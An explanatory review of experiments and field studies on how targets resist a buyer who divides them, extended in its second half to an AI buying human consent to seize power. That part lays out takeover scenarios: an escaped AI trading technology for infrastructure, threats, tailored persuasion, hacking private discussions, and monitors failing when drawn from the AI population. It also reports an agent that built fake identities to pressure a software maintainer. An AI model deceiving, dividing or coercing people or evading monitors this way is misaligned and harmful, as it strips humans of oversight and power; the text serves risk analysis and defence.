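In theory, communication helps targets most when the buyer makes everyone the same offer at the same time, and much less when the buyer can offer some targets better terms or approach them one by one. Economists have tested parts of this prediction with students playing small versions of the exclusive-contract game, mostly with one buyer and two targets. The field evidence is about wages and votes, and it fits the models less closely.

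### What two targets do without talk

*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) tested how targets behave when they cannot communicate and have to guess each other's choices. The 198 participants were students at the University of Copenhagen. In each group, one played the buyer and two played the targets. If both targets refused, each got 500 points and the buyer got 50. If at least one accepted, each target got 165 points plus any payment it had accepted, and the buyer got 500 minus what it paid. Before payments, the buyer gained 450 points from success and each target lost 335.

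Everyone played 20 rounds with changing partners and earned €19 on average. The loss of 335 points was worth 6.70 Danish kroner, or slightly less than €1. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention a rival firm.

Each participant played under one of four sets of rules. The table's second column gives the theoretical price of success when targets can agree to refuse. The other columns give the results, in points.

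| How the buyer makes offers | Price in theory | Success rate | Average paid when successful | Buyer's average payoff | Two targets' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, equal | 670 (no deal) | 53% | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| At once, may differ | 335 | 59% | 254 | 166 | 755 |
| In turn, second target sees the first offer | 0 or 1 | 81% | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer hidden | 0 or 1 | 74% | 261 | 194 | 693 |

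With equal offers, the two targets averaged 791 points between them, compared with the 1,000 they would have had if they had always refused. Individual targets refused 65% of the time, but the buyer needed only one to accept, so it still succeeded in more than half the rounds.

However, the targets accepted only 5% of equal offers between 36 and 135 points, even though in theory each might sign for almost nothing if it expected the other to sign. Buyers mostly offered between 136 and 235 points.

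Risk dominance, the rule that favours the safer choice under uncertainty, predicts that both targets will accept any equal offer above 167.5. But even without communication, targets accepted only 48% of offers between 236 and 335, so many were willing to rely on each other to refuse.

#### Why unequal offers did not pay

Letting the buyer make different offers to the two targets did not significantly raise its success rate. Only 27% of the pairs of offers followed the divide-and-conquer plan, with more than 335 for one target and little or nothing for the other. Buyers earned 119 points on average when they used the plan and 183 when they didn't. They earned the most, an average of 208, when both offers were between 36 and 236.

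One reason is that divide and conquer is expensive, and a buyer facing targets who cannot talk can spend less by making both a moderate offer and hoping that one accepts. The other is that the plan was less reliable than it should have been. Targets turned down 29% of offers above 335 points, even though accepting such an offer left a target better off whatever the other target did.

### What talk changes when everyone answers at once

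Landeo and Spier (2009) added communication to a similar game. A buyer faced two targets and again needed only one of them, but could choose from only four possible payments. In some sessions, the targets sent each other non-binding statements of what they intended to do before they answered.

When buyers made both targets the same offer, letting the targets talk to each other reduced the buyers' success rate, and buyers responded with more generous offers. The theory predicts this when the targets can refuse jointly and neither wants to break the refusal.

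Being able to make different offers helped the buyer only when the targets could talk to each other. When they couldn't, the buyer was no more successful than when it had to treat both targets alike, a result Boone and colleagues also found later. According to Boone and colleagues, targets who could talk were better at refusing equal offers together. Equal offers therefore worked less well, and the buyer gained from being able to discriminate.

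Buyers seem to have understood this, since Landeo and Spier observed divide-and-conquer offers more often when the targets could talk. This is good evidence for the theory because it concerns the buyer's response as well as the targets' success. It also means that an experiment that requires the buyer to make equal offers can overstate how much talking protects the targets.

#### Larger groups

With only two targets, each needs to trust just one other person. Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the number of targets and the share of signatures the buyer needed, with equal offers throughout. Exclusion was again less likely when the targets could talk. The buyer also succeeded less often when it needed a larger share, but the number of targets had no significant effect.

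The effect of the required share is consistent with miscoordination among the targets. If they could reliably refuse together, an equal offer below their full loss would fail whatever share the buyer needed. But the share matters a great deal if some targets accept by mistake or out of caution, because it determines how many can accept before the buyer succeeds.

Smith's result on group size is mildly encouraging for larger groups. But it does not test Segal and Whinston's finding that exclusion can become free when the same total harm is split among more targets, because that finding applies to offers made one after another.

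#### Advice from the excluded rival

The rival that the buyer wants to keep out also has a reason to communicate with the targets. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth participant as the rival, who made no decisions in the game but earned more if both targets refused. In some sessions, the rival could send both targets free-form messages after they had seen the buyer's offers. These messages reduced exclusion and led buyers to offer more.

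The targets did not need to talk to each other for this to work. The rival sent both the same suggestion, and it shared their interest in a joint refusal. In Innes and Sexton's theory, the rival signs contracts with customers, but in the laboratory its advice alone had some effect.

In both of Landeo and Spier's experiments, targets accepted more often when a person in the room made the offers than when they knew a computer was repeating offers that human buyers had made earlier. The choices were worth the same to them in both cases, and the models do not predict a difference. One explanation is that people feel they should return a favour when someone chooses to make them a reasonable offer. If so, to hold out, a target has to overcome some goodwill towards the buyer as well as doubts about the other targets.

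### Offers in turn

In Boone and colleagues' game, the buyer could profitably pay the second target more than 335 if the first refused, so in theory the first should sign without payment.

Sequential offers raised the buyer's success rate to 81% when the second target could see what the first had been offered, and to 74% when it could not. Both rates were significantly higher than with simultaneous offers, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The price was still far from zero, as first targets received offers of about 184 points on average and almost never accepted 35 or less.

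Their refusals made sense, given what happened next. This table follows the game after the first target had answered.

| | First offer shown | First offer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer to the first target | 182 | 186 |
| First targets who accepted | 61% | 54% |
| Second targets who accepted after a refusal | 51% | 43% |
| Average offer to the second target after an acceptance | 6 | 4 |

When the first offer was visible, a first target who refused avoided the loss of 335 points in 49% of cases, so refusing was worth about 164 points on average. When the offer was hidden, refusing avoided the loss in 57% of cases and was worth about 191 points. Signing for a single point would therefore have been a bad deal. The actual offers were close to these averages.

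Buyers' threats failed so often partly because buyers did not always carry them out. After a refusal, more than a third of their offers to the second target were 335 or less, and second targets rejected most of these. But second targets also rejected between a quarter and a third of the offers above 335.

The second target gave up very little by making those rejections. When a buyer succeeded after a first refusal, it paid about 350 points, 15 more than the second target's loss. A second target who rejected such an offer gave up those 15 points and saved the first target 335. Some second targets may have acted out of solidarity, although resentment of the buyer would lead to the same choice. In the theory, a buyer can overcome such a small reluctance by paying a little more, but few of these buyers did.

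#### Bargaining without a conversation

Boone and colleagues compare the first targets' behaviour with that of people in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. People often reject small offers, and proposers learn to offer more.

They also suggest a more formal explanation, in which the buyer and each target split the gain from a deal equally:

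1. If the first target has refused, a deal with the second brings the buyer 450 and costs the target 335. The gain is 115, so each gets 57.50, and the buyer pays 392.50.
2. The buyer would then be left with 107.50 points. If it signs the first target instead, it pays the second nothing and has 500 before paying the first. The first target receives 165 points either way, before any payment.
3. A deal with the first target therefore saves the buyer 392.50. Half of that is 196.25, which is the payment to the first target.

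The prediction is close to the average first offers of 182 and 186, but much too high for second targets, who were offered about 277 on average after a refusal. Still, it shows that earlier targets also become more expensive if a pivotal target can bargain for a share of the gain.

As participants gained experience over the 20 rounds, the average cost of success fell by only about two points a round when the first offer was visible. It rose by about four points a round when the buyer had to make equal offers at once.

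In an earlier set of sessions, all the participants played the equal-offer game before moving to another version. Sequential offers then raised the buyer's success rate only if the second target could not see the first offer. Boone and colleagues suggest that relatively good results in the first game had raised the targets' expectations and made their cooperation harder to break. Shared experience may therefore partly substitute for communication.

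These targets could not make promises to one another, so the experiment does not show whether an agreement to refuse would survive sequential offers. In theory it would not, but many second targets refused profitable offers, which gives some reason for doubt. A second target who had promised to refuse might be even more reluctant to take an extra 15 points at the first target's expense.

### A leader who can favour one target

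Getting targets to hold out by talking is harder if the buyer can leave one of them unharmed. Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, studied a leader who could take from two other players or from only one of them. The leader failed only if both players challenged, and challenging was costly. When the leader took from both, each player had a reason to challenge if they expected the other to, but when the leader took from only one, the other had no selfish reason to help.

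Leaders took nothing in 7% of cases when the two players could not communicate, and in 25% to 37% of cases when they could, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader's decision. Purely selfish players would not have produced this increase, so some people must have been willing to pay to defend someone else, or leaders must have feared that others would.

Even in the best case, leaders went ahead 63% of the time. When group members talked before the leader acted, leaders who could read the messages used them to decide whom to target. A group that discusses its plans openly shows the buyer which members are least likely to resist.

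### Wages in Indian villages

Villagers can punish one another later, unlike targets in laboratory experiments, who usually part as strangers. In *Scabs*, Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) studied 183 Indian markets for casual daily labour. They worked with local employers to offer jobs to 502 workers, varying the wage and whether other workers could see the choice.

When the choice was private, 26% of workers accepted a wage below the going rate, compared with 1.8% when others could see. Visibility made no difference to how many accepted work at the going rate, so shyness about taking a job in public does not explain the gap.

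At the lower wage, these workers seem to have been in something like a prisoner's dilemma. About a quarter of them wanted the job even though wage cuts would hurt workers as a group, so a promise to refuse would have been weak on its own. Fear of what others would think or do kept almost all of them from accepting. Informal penalties are credible because workers were willing to give up their own money to punish anonymous labourers who had accepted a wage cut, including some in distant regions whom they had no prospect of working beside.

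The study offered real jobs to people who needed work, so it is stronger evidence on social enforcement than any of the laboratory games. But no single worker's refusal decided whether wages would fall, so the study does not test how people behave when they know their own choice decides the outcome. The results also suggest that an employer could weaken the enforcement by making offers in private. Three-quarters of workers refused even private offers, perhaps because they had accepted the norm as their own, expected others to find out or did not want the job at that wage.

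### Votes in Uganda

Blattman, Larreguy, Marx and Reid (2019), in *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely?*, studied an attempt to create such a norm. Before Uganda's 2016 election, civil society organizations campaigned against vote buying in 1,427 villages with about half a million voters. The researchers helped design the campaign so that they could compare villages that received it with others.

The campaign did not reduce the gifts that politicians offered for votes, and it persuaded few people to refuse them. But it did shift votes from well-funded incumbents, who do most of the vote buying, to challengers with less money. The researchers attribute this partly to a weaker sense of obligation, as some voters took the gift and then voted for the candidate they preferred. Changes in candidates' tactics also contributed.

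Models of exclusive contracts don't include this way of resisting, because in them accepting the money and giving consent are the same act. A voter with a secret ballot can take the money and still vote against the buyer. Voters therefore don't have to trust each other to turn down money, which is the hardest part of a joint refusal. The tactic would not work for a customer who has signed an enforceable contract, or for a legislator whose vote is public.

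## Human groups facing an AI buyer

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI could gain power by making deals with some people at the expense of everyone else. The targets of these deals could be governments, firms, legislators or voters. No published study seems to have tested whether an AI can buy the consent of a majority. The case for concern consists of scenarios, historical analogies and formal models. Observed evidence covers only parts of the problem, mainly persuasion and impersonation.

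### Scenarios in which an AI divides people

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, described one scenario in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An AI that has escaped its developers' control approaches countries that are behind in AI and offers them advanced technology in return for server farms and robots that it would control. Each government might distrust the offer but fear that a rival will accept if it declines. Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish. Shulman replied that the AI would have plausible arguments and might negotiate better than any human. He also said he thinks an AI takeover is less likely than not.

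Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which Daniel Kokotajlo had discussed in a 2020 essay. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly begin as a conflict between humans advised by AI and other humans.

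The analogy has limits. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. Disease and civil war weakened the empires in two of his three examples, but not in the third, the Portuguese capture of ports around the Indian Ocean. Cortés's allies in Mexico also differ from the targets in the models, who know that the buyer's success will hurt them. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and joined Cortés because they expected to gain from his victory.

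### What the AI gains and what the targets lose

To overcome a joint refusal, a buyer must gain enough from success to pay the targets it needs, and an AI might gain a great deal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models an AI that gets more output from each unit of resources as it becomes more capable. If its goals are insatiable, the value it places on another unit, relative to the value humans place on it, grows without limit as its capability increases. In the running example, such a buyer could afford to compensate the group for its whole loss of 50.

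But an AI can't necessarily pay with what it hopes to gain, because before it wins it can provide only the money, technology and services it already has. Shulman thinks its technology alone could be worth as much as the planet, which would make this limit unimportant, but that is speculation.

Each target's loss may also exceed what success is worth to the buyer. Suppose each target in the voting version would lose 45 instead of 10, while success is still worth 40 to the buyer. A target whose vote decides the outcome now demands more than the buyer would gain. Unequal payments therefore fail. Approaching the targets one at a time also fails, because a target who refuses knows that the buyer won't pay anyone else enough to complete the majority. The buyer can still succeed if the targets each accept because they expect the others to.

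A takeover that led to death or a permanent loss of power would probably be a loss of this kind. This gives the targets some protection, but only if they recognize the danger. A government that expects to lose only a little influence from the deal will accept a much smaller payment.

The AI could also make accepting less harmful or refusing more harmful. Shulman suggests that it might promise its allies better treatment afterwards, or threaten mass death and protect only those who surrender. Even a modest threat lowers the price. Suppose the buyer in the contract version can make anyone who refuses lose 4, whether or not the buyer succeeds. A target whose refusal would stop the buyer then needs only 6 to sign, because it would lose 4 by refusing. The coordinated price falls from 30 to 18.

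In Mohseni's model, threats can make a peaceful bargain harmful to the weaker side. Each side will accept anything better than what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI can take land, energy or materials from humans when there is no deal, humans may accept terms that leave them worse off than they were before AI existed.

An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them resources only in return for what they add to its output, unless they can harm it. Suppose that humans need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and that this share is also enough to sustain their work. If the AI could produce 60% of its full output without their help, it would give up to 40% of the resources to keep that help, so both sides can benefit from a deal. If it could produce 80% alone, it would give at most 20%, which is less than humans need. Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less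 on humans as it improves, but doesn't derive this from the model.

One reasonable objection is that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni attributes it to Barnett and accepts that humans lose nothing when talks fail if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything of theirs. The disagreement is about whether the AI would want the resources humans use.

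### When one acceptance is enough

The models usually assume that the buyer needs a majority or some other large share of the group. This fits an AI that wants a legislature to pass a law. But in Shulman's scenario, the AI might need only one country to give it factories and computers. He adds that an AI that can greatly strengthen its allies needs fewer of them.

The purchase is cheaper when the buyer needs fewer targets. In the running example, the coordinated price is 30 when the buyer needs three of the five targets and 10 when it needs only one. The targets' mistakes also matter much more when the buyer needs fewer of them. Suppose each target independently has a 10% chance of accepting because it misjudges the offer. The chance that at least three accept is about 0.9%, compared with 41% for at least one.

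Mohseni finds a related problem for groups that supply something the AI needs. If several identical groups can each provide it, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if the talks failed, however much the AI depends on the input. A coalition that controls the whole supply can demand more, but only its members are sure to benefit. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, a small group that controls such an input stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of humanity stops being better off much earlier, unless the AI cares about people.

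These results concern the sale of inputs such as labour or computer chips, not votes, but they still suggest that people need to coordinate across all possible suppliers. This may be harder than organizing one legislature or country.

### Promises that fall due after the AI has won

A buyer that becomes much more powerful by succeeding may have no reason to pay afterwards. Mohseni draws on an established argument from the study of war, which holds that a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The other side may then prefer to act while it still can, even if a binding promise would leave both better off.

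The problem affects some of the buyer's methods more than others.

| Buyer's method | When payment is due | Does the AI have to keep a promise after winning? |
|---|---|---|
| Small equal payments | On acceptance | No |
| Large payments to some targets | On acceptance | No |
| Offers in turn | On acceptance | No |
| Extra pay for decisive votes | After success | Yes |

This doubt most affects payments for decisive votes, because the buyer owes the extra 10 only after the measure has passed. If the measure gives the AI enough power to ignore its debts, a target whose vote is decisive should expect nothing extra. That leaves only the small payment for voting yes, and the targets can defeat that offer by refusing it together.

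The AI could try to solve the problem by locking up the money beforehand, as in the blockchain attack that Buterin described. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents might serve as commitment devices that carry out actions when complicated conditions are met. Such a commitment might work for money, provided the AI could not later take control of whatever holds it. But it is hard to see how anyone could make a promise of good treatment after a takeover binding in this way.

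Paying in advance avoids the problem but makes the AI rely on the targets. A legislator with a secret vote could take the money and vote no, as some Ugandan voters did with gifts from politicians. Shulman suggests the AI could hand over some things with immediate benefits that the other side can check. The two sides could exchange technology for infrastructure in small steps, so that neither has to trust the other with much at once. The last step remains a problem if it gives the AI decisive power.

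Human governments could face the same difficulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure other countries if it had AI powerful enough to overwhelm them. It leaves verification to further research and suggests that an agreement between several countries might allow stronger restraints than one country could impose on itself.

People may accept an AI's offer even when they doubt its promises. Shulman points out that a government facing certain destruction might accept terms it cannot verify, because an unreliable promise would be better than destruction. Mohseni concludes that people should set up ways to bind an AI while they can still stop its development, since later terms will reflect the AI's greater power.

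### The order of approach and the secrecy of offers

An AI could run many copies of itself, so it could negotiate with every target at once or approach them in any order, giving it more control over timing than most human buyers have. Approaching targets in turn gives the buyer a strong advantage, but only when each target can see that earlier acceptances are final.

Some deals with an AI might be hard to reverse. Shulman argues that an AI could quickly make its first allies too dangerous for other countries to attack. But early support can also disappear. Kokotajlo notes that during the conquest of Mexico, some city-states joined Cortés and later abandoned him, while many others stayed loyal to the Aztecs.

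A government that helped an escaped AI would also have good reason to hide that help. Other governments would then have no proof that refusing was useless, which should make it easier for them to hold out. But rumours of a secret deal might persuade them that someone had already accepted. The AI would have to choose between keeping the help secret to protect its allies and publicizing it to discourage other governments from resisting.

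Private conversations would let an AI give each person different arguments as well as different terms. The evidence on whether tailored arguments are more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a later large study that found only small effects from personalization.

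The AI might also have an advantage in finding out what the targets say and do. Shulman says it could hack into computer systems to gather secret information about the people it deals with. In Cason and Mui's laboratory experiment, leaders used players' messages to choose whom to target, and an AI that could read a group's private discussions could do the same. If it could also see how people voted, a secret ballot would no longer protect those who took the AI's money and then voted against it.

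### Persuasion and impersonation

A buyer can save money by changing what a target expects the others to do. Suppose the buyer offers 4 to a target in the contract version. Signing leaves the target with a certain net loss of 6, while refusing means losing 10 if at least three others sign and nothing otherwise. The target does better by signing if it thinks the chance that at least three others will sign is above 60%. If the buyer can raise that estimate to 90%, an offer slightly above 1 is enough.

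An AI buyer could do this by inventing people who support the deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in its *Incident Report* (2026) that an AI agent created fake online identities during a cybersecurity test and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve a harmful change. The maintainer refused. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, but found no evidence of resulting harm.

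The agent was trying to complete a technical task, not to buy anyone's consent, and the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But the incident shows that an AI can use false identities to pressure someone without being instructed to deceive.

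The maintainer had the power to block the change alone. In the models, a target in that position is the most likely to refuse. A member of a large group is in a weaker position because false messages could convince them that their refusal doesn't matter. Impersonation could also undermine a pact to refuse. If D receives a message that A has decided to accept, D needs a way to check that A sent it. Meeting in person or using a channel the group set up beforehand would help.

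The evidence is stronger that AI can change people's minds in ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems changed attitudes more than any group of human persuaders did.

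| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A group that controlled the channel could therefore reduce the AI's advantage by limiting the length and speed of messages.

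In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. This shows that the effect extends to small amounts of real money, but not that people would sell something valuable or break an agreement with others.

The AI's effect on attitudes had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. This would limit an AI that needed lasting support or had to win repeated votes. It would matter less for a permanent contract, because the target would have to stay persuaded only until signing.

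Shulman told Patel that people often resist persuasion, and he expects an AI to combine it with payments and threats. No experiment has measured how much this combination would reduce the price of consent.

### What could help people refuse

Convincing evidence of the danger may be the most useful thing people could share. Shulman argues that if experiments showed an AI planning a takeover, each government would have a stronger reason to cooperate and would also expect its rivals to cooperate. In the models, this would lead targets to demand more for their consent and make them less likely to accept out of fear that others would.

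This depends on how clear the evidence is. An AI that appears friendly during tests could leave governments uncertain. Shulman also worries that people will treat a risk of 1% or 0.1% as zero and resume competing. He suggests governments could use the time gained by early cooperation to make their actions more transparent to one another, so that each could respond if another broke an agreement.

People in competing AI companies can already coordinate publicly, as the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows. A public letter is weaker evidence that they would refuse a bribe, because signing one doesn't require turning down a private offer that would make them better off.

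*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models how unity affects a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing human workers. The movement's opponent is another movement that favours replacement, not an AI making offers. The two sides fight a series of battles until one loses all its territory, and dividing a side into more parts makes each part weaker.

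The table gives the formula's results for an opponent with four parts when the two sides have equal total strength and when the opponent is four times as strong.

| Parts in the workers' movement | Chance of winning, equal strength | Chance of winning, opponent four times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 20% |
| 2 | 76% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.4% |

Unity therefore matters most against a strong opponent. Members will unite if the better chance of winning is worth what they must give up. With the stronger opponent, uniting four parts into one raises the chance of winning by almost 20 percentage points, so each member should be willing to give up to about a fifth of what victory is worth to them. Members who care little about the future, or who underestimate what they stand to lose, may not make that sacrifice. Park and Tegmark say this helps explain why people whose jobs are not yet at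 risk give little support to those already losing work.

In their model, a larger coalition forms only if every member agrees. A buyer could block it by paying one member to stay out, so uniting against an AI that can make offers would probably be harder than it is in the model.

AI could help people make binding commitments to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, which people and organizations cannot reliably do. A group might let such a system check whether members had accepted secret payments, without the system revealing their other affairs. AI mediators might also help members find terms they could all accept. These tools could make a joint refusal easier to organize and enforce, but they could also help a buyer check that targets had done what it paid for.

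People could also make their own offers to AI systems. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* argues that AI companies should make their promises to AIs more credible, since AIs may respond to a higher chance that humans will keep their word. It roughly estimates that reserving 10% of a company's equity for such payments could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 1% in relative terms, or about 0.1 percentage points.

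AI tools protect a group only if the buyer doesn't control them. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs have already subverted the computers that people use to supervise them, so people couldn't trust an AI mediator or inspector either. In Mohseni's simple model of how AI monitors could fail, aligned AIs leave a fifth of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 80% of their resources. The expected loss is 40%, more than the fifth that aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs die out while they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer as misalignment spreads, and misaligned AIs take over once they are more than half of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.
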